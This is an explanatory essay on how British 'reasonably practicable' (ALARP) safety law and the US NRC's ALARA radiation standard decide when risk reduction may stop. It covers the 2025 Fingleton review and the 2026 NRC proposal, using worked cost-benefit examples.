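The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine's owner could reasonably have secured an underground road whose side collapsed and killed a miner. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" demands less than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avoid it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may refuse a measure only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight the owner may give to cost. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applies the same standard to employers in general.

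Suppose a machine guard costs £30,000 and would prevent £10,000 of expected harm. Someone who maximises expected utility refuses it. To refuse it, a British employer has to show that £30,000 is grossly disproportionate to £10,000. HSE uses the term "proportion factor" for the highest ratio of sacrifice to benefit that an employer must accept. It has no formula for this factor, but insists that the disproportion must always be gross. It also believes that the factor should be higher where the risk is higher, though no authoritative case has settled the point. HSE ignores what a firm can afford, and the employer must subtract anything the measure saves from its cost.

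HSE justifies this bias towards safety partly on the grounds that estimates of cost and benefit are imprecise and that mistakes do more harm where the risk is high. But HSE also notes that the uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely accidents with severe consequences, and a factor that falls as the risk falls gives those accidents the least extra protection. Perhaps a better defence is that the owner has a motive to find that the benefits are small, because she pays for the measures while other people bear much of the risk, and she usually produces the estimates. Requiring the cost to be far larger than the benefit makes a skewed estimate less likely to justify leaving a measure out.

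### Two levels of risk

The thresholds came later, after Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1987 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so in 1988, setting out a framework with three regions, and extended it to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Region | Yearly risk of death | What the operator must do | What the regulator does |
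|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk, whatever the benefits of the activity, except in unusual circumstances | Considers stopping the activity |
| Tolerable | Between the two levels | Take every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate | Presses for further measures |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Take every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate | Does not usually press for more |

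In this system, a tolerable risk is one that people may run for its benefits as long as the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. The law requires this reduction, but the boundaries between the regions are only regulators' policy.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates safety at British nuclear sites, turned the two boundaries into a pair of numbers for each of nine targets, an upper Basic Safety Level and a lower Basic Safety Objective. Two of the upper levels are also legal limits on radiation dose, at 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year for workers and 1 mSv a year for the public. ONR expects a new plant to meet the other upper levels too, but an old plant that misses one may keep running if its operator has no reasonably practicable remedy in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce the risk.

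### The plant under a disproportion factor of ten

Suppose the owner of the imaginary plant must accept any measure that costs up to ten times the loss it prevents. After she has spent x million pounds, the next pound prevents 10e^(−x) pounds of expected loss. She may therefore stop when ten times this amount equals one pound:

10 × 10e^(−x) = 1, so e^x = 100 and x = 4.61

The yearly probability of an accident is then 1 in 100,000.

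| Rule | Safety spending | Yearly accident probability | Expected deaths in 50 years | Price of preventing one more death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximisation | £2.30 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | £2 million |
| Gross disproportion, factor of ten | £4.61 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | £20 million |
| Satisficing, threshold of 1 in a million | £6.91 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005 | £200 million |
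| Safety maximisation | No stopping point | Always falling | Always falling | Rises without limit |

A constant factor of ten has the same effect as valuing each death at £20 million. That is more than the American value of $14.2 million, so she would spend more than an American owner who compared costs with benefits without such a factor.

In practice the factor may change with the risk. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reports that people in the nuclear industry have taken it to be 10 at the upper level and 1 at the lower. If it falls by three each time the risk falls tenfold, from 10 at 1 in 1,000 to 1 at 1 in a million, the owner stops spending at about £3.90 million, with a risk of about 1 in 49,000 and a factor of about 5. A factor of 1 is ordinary cost-benefit analysis and is hard to reconcile with HSE's view that the disproportion must always be gross.

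The answer also depends on whether the owner assesses measures one at a time or as a package. HSE tells its inspectors to compare each option with the present situation or, for a new installation, with a design known to be reasonably practicable. Among the options that pass, the owner must choose the one with the lowest remaining risk. Suppose the comparison starts from the £2.30 million design, which leaves an expected loss of £1 million. A design costing about £12.3 million would remove nearly all of this loss for an extra £10 million. Its extra cost is about ten times its extra benefit, so the package passes, even though the last few million pounds remove almost none of the loss. The inspector can avoid this result by requiring each measure in the package to pass separately.

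### Why the lower threshold does not end the duty

Under ONR's policy, once a plant meets a Basic Safety Objective, the lower threshold, further study of its safety case would be a poor use of inspectors' time. But the law still requires the operator to take any reasonably practicable measure that would reduce the risk further. She may also be entitled to stop before reaching the objective, if every remaining measure is grossly disproportionate in cost.

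This avoids the worst flaw of a pure threshold, which would let an owner below it refuse even a free safety improvement. British law requires the plant's owner to fit the free valve that halves the risk, even when that risk is only 1 in a million. The valve would prevent £5,000 of expected loss, so with a factor of ten she would have to pay up to £50,000 for it. An inspector might never check whether she did, because the threshold lets him spend his time on more dangerous plants. Being below it doesn't mean she has done everything she should.

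A duty to keep reducing risk can still limit what an owner has to spend. At 1 in a million, the plant's remaining expected loss is £10,000, so no further measure can be worth more than £100,000, even with a factor of ten. If the same accident would kill 10,000 people, the limit is £10 million, and the inspector may be wrong to lose interest because each person's risk is small. HSE accepts that the comparison should take account of accidents that kill many people at once. In either case somebody has to do the calculation, because the duty alone doesn't tell the owner when further measures have become absurd.

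### The 2025 Nuclear Regulatory Review

Fingleton, an economist who used to run the Office of Fair Trading, argued that this had already happened in the nuclear industry. The Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, had asked him to lead a taskforce on how Britain could build nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without compromising safety. In his final report, published in November 2025, he claimed that operators and regulators had come to focus on the words "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable". He wrote that ALARP sometimes worked as a ratchet, requiring ever lower risks for negligible benefits.

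His clearest example was the objective for radiation doses to people living near a nuclear site. ONR derived it from the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year and the linear no-threshold model, under which each sievert of radiation adds 5% to a person's risk of fatal cancer:

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv a year

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. In Cornwall, where more radon, a radioactive gas, comes out of the ground, the average is 8.3 mSv. One transatlantic flight gives a passenger about 0.08 mSv, four times the yearly objective. The international body whose recommendations British law follows advises planning for a public dose of no more than 0.3 mSv a year from a single source, and operators in Canada and Japan typically plan for 0.1 to 0.3 mSv.

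These comparisons alone do not show that 0.02 mSv is too low, because a resident of Cornwall may accept radon without accepting an equal dose from a power station. Starr's attempt to infer acceptable risk from existing risk had the same weakness. The cost of removing the dose is better evidence. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, removing an annual risk of 1 in a million is worth £2 per person per year, or £20 if that value is multiplied by ten. Redesigning a reactor to spare a few thousand neighbours this dose is therefore unlikely to be good value.

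Some objectives also fell for reasons unrelated to harm. When ONR's predecessor revised its principles in 2006, it lowered the dose objectives because average doses in the industry had declined. ONR acknowledges in its guidance that estimates of the risk from radiation had not changed significantly. Simon's satisficer may reasonably raise his aspiration level after an easy search, but a fall in average doses shows only that past reductions were achievable, and the next reduction may cost far more.

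### Lifting heights and filters

The other ratchet Fingleton described works through "relevant good practice", meaning the established measures that regulators accept as reducing a risk far enough. For everyday hazards this is a sensible shortcut, since a builder can follow the published guidance on ladders without calculating the chance of a fall. According to ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, good practice has no legal basis, operators may choose another approach, and "good" does not mean "best". But ONR also says it does not usually accept less protection than current good practice provides. If each new plant adds a refinement that then becomes good practice, the standard rises without anyone weighing the total cost.

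Fingleton's main example was the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for British approval. Its spent-fuel pool was on the operating deck, as is normal for boiling-water reactors. Some inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifting heights at Sizewell B as good practice, although that reactor has a fundamentally different design. The alternatives they raised included a second lifting system, major changes to the building, and ramps, one of which needed a structure 230 metres long. Fingleton judged these grossly disproportionate, and some would have increased the risk. ONR accepted the original design after considerable delay and expense.

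The same reactor also got extra air filters in its waste and fuel-handling buildings. Fingleton put the dose reduction at a ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If he meant the public limit of 1 mSv, the filters lowered the most exposed person's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 200 million. That reduction is worth a penny a year if preventing a death is valued at £2 million.

It is hard to know how typical these cases are. Fingleton did not cite the evidence for his case studies, partly to let people in the industry speak openly, so outsiders cannot easily check them. The lifting case is also better evidence of how the assessment was conducted than of how the legal test works. The test already allowed Hitachi-GE to refuse a grossly disproportionate ramp, and the company eventually won under it.

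Fingleton blamed operators as well as regulators. Operators often add a safety measure because they expect an argument with the regulator to cost more than the measure. New companies fear that objecting would damage their reputation. Inspectors may say that a proposal is not good enough without saying what would be. Operators routinely calculate how much a measure would reduce the risk, but they seldom compare that reduction with the measure's cost, and most of their arguments against further measures are purely qualitative. The Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months by pressing for more proportionate earthquake protection at a new building.

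The legal comparison also leaves out some of the effects of delay. By Fingleton's figures, one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, and burning gas also damages people's health. ONR cannot count these benefits when it decides whether one more filter is reasonably practicable. Wildavsky made a similar complaint about nuclear power in 1979. The complaint gives governments a good reason to consider what would replace a reactor when they set the thresholds, but it would be harder to apply to a single filter, which may not delay the reactor at all.

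### Two proposals to change where the duty stops

Fingleton recommended that the government, rather than ONR, define which nuclear risks are tolerable, and that it direct regulators to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as already ALARP "unless there are strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". He considered an absolute safe harbour, a fixed level at which the duty would always end, but preferred a presumption with exceptions.

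The operator as well as the inspector could then stop at the lower threshold, so this part of the system would be satisficing in the ordinary sense. The change would do little harm at the imaginary plant, where only £10,000 of expected loss remains at 1 in a million, and the owner would no longer have to pay to prove that nothing more was worth doing. But the free valve would be a problem again, because officials would have to decide whether a measure that costs nothing is itself a "strong and compelling" reason, or whether the owner may ignore it.

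The other proposal was to replace gross disproportion with simple proportionality. Fingleton found the case law inconsistent. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), a Supreme Court case about hearing damage in knitting factories, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", which requires only that the employer do what is reasonably practicable. Lawyers disagree about whether this remark binds other courts. ONR's guide still uses gross disproportion as the usual test, citing *Edwards* and later rulings. Fingleton wanted legislation to settle the matter by listing the factors to weigh, including the nature and likelihood of the hazard, the number of people it could harm, the cost of the measure, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

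If proportionality means a factor of one, the plant's owner would spend £2.30 million instead of £4.61 million. She would save £2.30 million, but the expected number of deaths over 50 years would rise from 0.05 to 0.5, a saving of about £5.1 million for each additional expected death. That is a good exchange if preventing a death is valued at £2 million, but not if it is valued at the American figure. If she distrusted her own risk estimates, she would have a further reason to keep some of the margin.

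### The government's response and ONR's new numbers

The government had accepted all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations in principle, but its full response in March, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), was more cautious about these two. The government agreed that 0.02 mSv was "overly conservative", but it promised an expert panel instead of the direction Fingleton wanted. The panel was due to report by June 2026 and would consider, among other things, whether to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP. The government ruled out changes to the legal dose limits, HSE's framework for other industries, and the linear no-threshold model, which American reformers were attacking.

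The government said it would define gross disproportion in law, after a consultation to make sure that the change did not reduce the protection of workers and the public. This promise is hard to reconcile with Fingleton's proposal. If the law now requires a factor well above one, lowering it to one reduces protection, as it does at the imaginary plant. The government could keep its promise by writing the present test into legislation, or by arguing that Lord Mance was right and the law never required more than proportionality.

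Progress was slower than planned. At the end of September, Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some of the clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late. Earlier that month, ONR had told the Chancellor that it had published revised guidance on safety cases and was looking for decisions it could simplify, while remaining "unwavering on safety" (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). In November, a new forum of nuclear chief executives also replied to the Chancellor, warning that Britain risked a gap in its energy security without urgent reform (nuclear-news, *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call*, 2026).

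In a consultation that opened in July, ONR (2026) proposed new numbers without waiting for the panel. "Regulatory Focus Levels" would replace Basic Safety Objectives. Defenders of the old objectives had said that the numbers only guided inspectors, but Fingleton replied that a number called an objective and listed among targets had predictably become a target. The new name is meant to prevent this. ONR states that the levels are not targets for operators and that inspectors should not seek further improvements once a plant meets them.

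The level for people living near a site would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year, and the level for employees who do not work with radiation from 0.1 to 0.5. Under the linear no-threshold model, 0.1 mSv a year carries a risk of 5 in a million, so the new level no longer matches HSE's boundary of 1 in a million. ONR chose it after considering likely doses around existing and modern plants and how accurately people can measure them. The American FDA once let the sensitivity of its instruments determine which residues were safe, with poor results. ONR relies only partly on measurement, but it does not explain why inspectors should stop at a risk of 5 in a million.

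The legal duty would stay the same. ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) still says operators must take "all reasonably practicable steps" to prevent accidents. ONR planned to publish the final version by the end of 2026, and to update its risk framework once it had the panel's findings.

In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue that the whole programme rests on assumption instead of evidence, plays down safety risks and denies any trade-offs. They also object that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. Fingleton took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given, so his report provides no answer to that objection.

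They are right that the reforms involve trade-offs, but some are much larger than others. Suppose 10,000 people near a site each received an extra 0.08 mSv a year because inspectors stopped at 0.1 mSv instead of 0.02. The model predicts 0.04 additional deaths a year, which is a loss of £80,000 at £2 million per death, and real doses would mostly be lower. Design changes to a reactor can easily cost more than that. Reducing the disproportion factor from ten to one could matter much more, because it would apply to accidents as well as routine doses, and at the imaginary plant it makes an accident ten times as likely.

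## The American dispute over radiation doses

American radiation rules, like ONR's objective for people living near a nuclear site, are based on the linear no-threshold model. Regulators built the ALARA standard on this model, requiring anyone who handles radioactive material to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The Trump administration has been dismantling ALARA since May 2025, and the NRC now argues that the firms and hospitals it licenses could not tell when they had done enough to meet the standard.

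American rules measure dose in rem. One rem is 10 millisieverts (mSv), and a millirem is a thousandth of a rem. The American limit for members of the public, 100 millirem a year, therefore equals the British limit of 1 mSv. The American limit for workers, 5 rem a year, is two and a half times the British one.

### A straight line down to zero

The NRC uses the same figure as ONR for the risk of fatal cancer, which comes to 5 in 10,000 for each rem:

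added risk = 0.0005 × dose in rem

One rem adds 1 in 2,000 to a person's risk, and 10 millirem adds 1 in 200,000. Under this linear model, which has no threshold, taking 10 millirem off a worker's dose does her the same good whether she would otherwise have received 20 millirem or 5 rem. Someone who cared only about safety would therefore have to keep lowering doses until they reached zero. If there were a threshold at, say, 1 rem, that person could stop there, because lowering a dose that was already below it would do no good.

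The evidence for the line comes largely from high doses, such as those atomic bomb survivors received. Among the survivors, cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. At lower doses, chance and small biases increasingly hide any effect. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, or about 20,000 in a group of 100,000, and chance alone typically moves that total by about 100. If everyone in the group received 10 rem, the model would predict 500 extra deaths, which would probably be detectable, but at 1 rem each it would predict only 50, too few to distinguish from chance variation.

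Cells can repair damaged DNA, so low doses may do less harm than the line implies. Radiation scientists partly allow for this by making the line less steep at low doses, but it still reaches zero risk only at zero dose. In three petitions that reached the NRC in 2015, the petitioners argued that low doses may be good for people, an idea known as hormesis. They wanted the agency to abolish ALARA and raise the public limit to match the workers' limit. The agency denied the petitions in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for hormesis and no authoritative scientific body that supported it as a basis for regulation.

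Nobody has found a threshold either. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies which concluded that any threshold is no higher than 1 rem. Even a proven threshold would therefore not make 5 rem a year harmless.

### What ALARA required

The International Commission on Radiological Protection, the expert body whose advice British law also follows, recommended in 1959 that doses be "as low as practicable". It later changed this to "as low as reasonably achievable", and now uses the term "optimisation". The idea took account of economic and social factors. The American definition in Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* includes "social, technical, economic, practical, and public policy considerations".

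Suppose 20 maintenance workers each receive 1 rem a year. Their combined dose is 20 person-rem a year. Each layer of shielding costs $10,000 a year and halves the remaining dose.

| Layers of shielding | Yearly dose per worker | Person-rem prevented by the last layer | Cost per person-rem prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 millirem | – | – |
| 1 | 500 millirem | 10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | 250 millirem | 5 | $2,000 |
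| 3 | 125 millirem | 2.5 | $4,000 |
| 4 | 63 millirem | 1.25 | $8,000 |
| 5 | 31 millirem | 0.625 | $16,000 |

The NRC values preventing one person-rem at $5,200 in 2014 dollars, a figure it gets by multiplying the value of a statistical life by the risk of fatal cancer per rem. With the risk figure above, this comes to $10.4 million per death prevented. At that value, the employer should install three layers but not the fourth. An employer who had to make the dose as low as possible would keep adding layers, while one who only had to stay within the 5-rem limit would install none.

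The employer can still stop adding layers under the linear model. The model makes every person-rem worth the same, whether the workers' doses are high or low, so she stops when averting the next one would cost more than it is worth. Doubts about the model can change the price she puts on a person-rem without changing her method. If she thought it only 50% likely that such doses do any harm, and thought the model was right if they do, she would pay up to $2,600 per person-rem and stop after two layers.

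The NRC described ALARA in much this way when it denied the petitions. Compliance depended on whether a licensee had taken reasonable measures to track doses and, if necessary, reduce them, not on whether doses were at an absolute minimum or the licensee had tried every possible method. One commissioner voted to deny the petitions on the grounds that the agency should not abolish ALARA "without convincing scientific evidence that low doses of radiation are not harmful".

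### From the executive order to the proposed rule

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order whose aims included raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. The order directed the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed doses below which a licensee need not reduce exposure further. That July, Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research centre, published a report in favour of abolishing ALARA. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, the laboratory also recommended higher dose limits for workers and the public.

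The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, acted first. It removed ALARA from its own radiation rules in January 2026 without directly replacing it. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the department's reasons included reducing "economic and operational burdens".

The NRC published its proposal on 1 July 2026. It had looked for a scientific basis for determinate limits on cancer risk and found none, and it kept the linear model because no agreed alternative was ready for use in regulation. It nevertheless proposed to delete ALARA from nearly all its regulations and guidance, saying that licensees and inspectors had often applied the standards "without a reasonable stopping point". It said people had gradually come to expect licensees to use any available way of reducing a dose, however small the dose or the reduction.

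The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 15 July, and the public had until 31 August to comment, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). McDermott (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, that the NRC expected to finish the rule "in the coming months". On 22 October the NRC finalised a different rule, which lets companies use test data from government demonstration reactors in their licence applications. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes that rule as the first major change to the agency's reactor regulations under the order. NRC announcements up to mid-November did not mention a final radiation rule.

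### The graded approach to dose management

The NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach to dose management". Licensees would have to take stronger measures each time expected doses passed a fixed level, so that nobody exceeded the limit.

| Expected yearly dose | What happens at this level |
|---|---|
| Worker, above 100 millirem | The licensee must train the worker in radiation safety |
| Worker, above 500 millirem | The licensee must monitor the worker's own dose |
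| Worker, above 5 rem | This is the limit, and the licensee may exceed it only under a special procedure |
| Member of the public, 25 millirem or more | The licensee can comply by comparing the cost of further measures with their benefit |
| Member of the public, above 100 millirem | This is the limit, and the licensee needs the NRC's permission to exceed it |

The three steps for workers are the NRC's examples, and the training and monitoring requirements already exist. The cost-benefit analysis is optional. Forthcoming guidance would describe it as one acceptable method and $5,200 per person-rem as one reasonable price, and licensees could propose others. A licensee using the method could refuse any measure that cost more than that. For members of the public, the licensee would not have to analyse doses below 25 millirem.

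The NRC would also change its rules on effluents, the radioactive gases and liquids that a site releases in normal operation. For many licensees, the constraint on airborne releases is now 10 millirem a year to the most exposed person. The NRC would raise it to 25, with matching changes for power reactors. A licensee that reached that level would have to report to the NRC every year and consider corrective measures that were worth their cost. If none were, it could propose a higher constraint, as long as it stayed below the public limit of 100 millirem.

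The agency's press release, NRC (2026), announced that dose limits for workers and the public would stay the same. The general limits would, but the proposal would make them easier to exceed. A worker could use allowance left over from earlier years. If she had received 1 rem in each of the past four years, she would have 21 rem left of the 25 allowed over five years, and her employer could let her receive up to 10 rem this year. Under the linear model, a 10-rem dose would raise her risk of fatal cancer by half a percentage point. A similar procedure has existed since 1991, but no licensee has used it, and the NRC thinks the paperwork put them off. The proposal would also let any licensee ask for a higher public limit and would remove the 500-millirem ceiling on such requests.

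### Savings and cancer risks

The NRC estimates that the proposal would save about $10.5 million a year: $9.53 million for the industry, $704,000 for the NRC itself, and $244,000 for the state regulators who share its work. Licensees would spend about 37,000 fewer hours a year on records and reports, mostly in industrial radiography, which uses radiation to inspect welds and other metalwork. So some of the saving probably comes from less paperwork rather than less shielding.

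At $5,200 per person-rem, the $10.5 million in savings would offset the harm from about 2,000 person-rem. If the change led 20,000 workers to receive an extra 100 millirem a year each, the harm would roughly cancel the savings, and the linear model would predict one additional death from each year's exposure. The comparison leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, including any reactors that companies would build sooner.

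The agency did calculate the effect of the higher effluent level on a person who received the full dose every year for 70 years.

| Yearly dose from effluents | Dose over 70 years | Added lifetime risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 millirem | 0.7 rem | 3.5 in 10,000 |
| 25 millirem | 1.75 rem | 8.75 in 10,000 |

The two risks differ by about 1 in 1,900. The NRC calls both small compared with the 20% chance of dying of cancer anyway. That comparison is not very informative, because almost any industrial risk is small compared with the overall risk of cancer. Both risks exceed the EPA's rough ceiling for airborne carcinogens, which is a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person.

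But few people are likely to receive such doses. When the EPA reviewed airborne releases from 412 sites for its 1989 rule, most sites gave nobody more than 1 millirem a year, and none gave anyone more than 10. The law requires the EPA to decide whether the NRC's rules still leave an "ample margin of safety", and the EPA would have to consult the NRC before changing its present finding. The NRC would value an extra 15 millirem a year as an annual loss of $78 for each person who receives it. If only a few households live close to a site, an expensive filter could easily cost more than the reduction in their doses is worth by that measure.

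### Whether doses would rise towards the limits

Supporters of the change mostly argue that ALARA was unclear. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the industry complained mainly that "reasonable" is subjective and that licensees had faced demands that safety did not justify. The NRC adds that licensees differ widely in what they will spend to prevent a person-rem, and that their benchmarks are generally well above $5,200. It also suggests that excessive caution may harm society more than the radiation does, because it holds back nuclear power, much as Wildavsky argued in 1979. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, played down the change, saying, "This is not erasing the entire rulebooks of radiation protection," according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*.

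The other side mainly worries that doses will creep up towards the limits once nobody has to keep them lower. Under the linear model, a worker who received the full limit of 5 rem every year would add 1 in 400 to her risk of fatal cancer with each year's work, or about 10% over a 40-year career. HSE treats a yearly risk above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers in almost all circumstances. American workers rarely receive even a small fraction of their limit, and the NRC itself attributes this to licensees' efforts, generally based on ALARA.

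McDermott reports that the NRC considers the limits well below the levels associated with health effects and expects the remaining standards and industry practice to stay effective. The first point fits poorly with the linear model, which the NRC is keeping and which implies some harm at every dose. The second is more convincing for existing plants, which already have equipment and procedures that keep doses low and could continue as before under the proposal. Nieh does not expect major changes there, but he does expect companies designing small new reactors to move faster, and they have no established practices to rely on. A designer who leaves out shielding to save money may commit workers to higher doses for decades.

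Cost-benefit analysis could prevent most of the creep if licensees had to act on it. In the shielding example, it would cut each worker's dose from 1,000 millirem to 125. But the proposal does not clearly require the employer to install even the first layer, which costs only $1,000 per person-rem. The NRC writes that reductions below the limits should be compulsory only when they are reasonable and also help licensees comply with the limits. A crew receiving 1 rem a year is already well within a 5-rem limit. The agency says the graded approach should avoid unnecessary exposure in work above the usual limit, and its later guidance may require more. If it doesn't, an employer already within the limit could leave out cheap shielding, just as the owner of the imaginary plant could refuse a free valve under a pure threshold.

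### A fault in the rule or in its application

The evidence suggests that the problem was mainly how ALARA was applied. ALARA always allowed licensees to weigh cost. The NRC said so plainly in 2021, and it had published a price per person-rem. Of the four complaints people make about safety rules with no stopping point, the one that best fits the NRC's account is that inspectors and licensees had stopped weighing cost in their decisions, although the regulation still allowed it.

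The wording made this easier, because people overlook "reasonably" in ALARA much as Fingleton said they did in ALARP. For example, the published summary of Brumfiel's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), a radio news story, describes ALARA as "designed to keep radiation exposure as low as possible". A licensee also risks a penalty for doing too little but not for spending too much, so one that is unsure what an inspector will consider reasonable has good reason to overspend.

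It is harder to judge how much money this wasted. The NRC cites regulatory experience to explain its proposal but describes no measure in the detail that Fingleton gave for British reactors. Spending above $5,200 per person-rem is not necessarily wasteful. When doses are high, an employer may have to divide a job among more workers to keep each within the limit, so shielding can reduce her wage bill as well as prevent cancers. If ALARA had caused enormous waste at existing sites, one might also expect the NRC to estimate savings of more than $10.5 million a year.

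The NRC considered keeping ALARA and explaining it better, but concluded that this would not solve the problem permanently. That is plausible, since its 2021 explanation apparently changed little. But it could have kept the duty and written a price into the regulation, requiring licensees to take any measure that cost less than $5,200 per person-rem and letting them refuse any that cost more. The employer in the example would then have to install three layers of shielding and could stop there. Licensees and inspectors might still disagree about the estimated dose or the right price, but they would no longer have to guess what the other meant by "reasonable".
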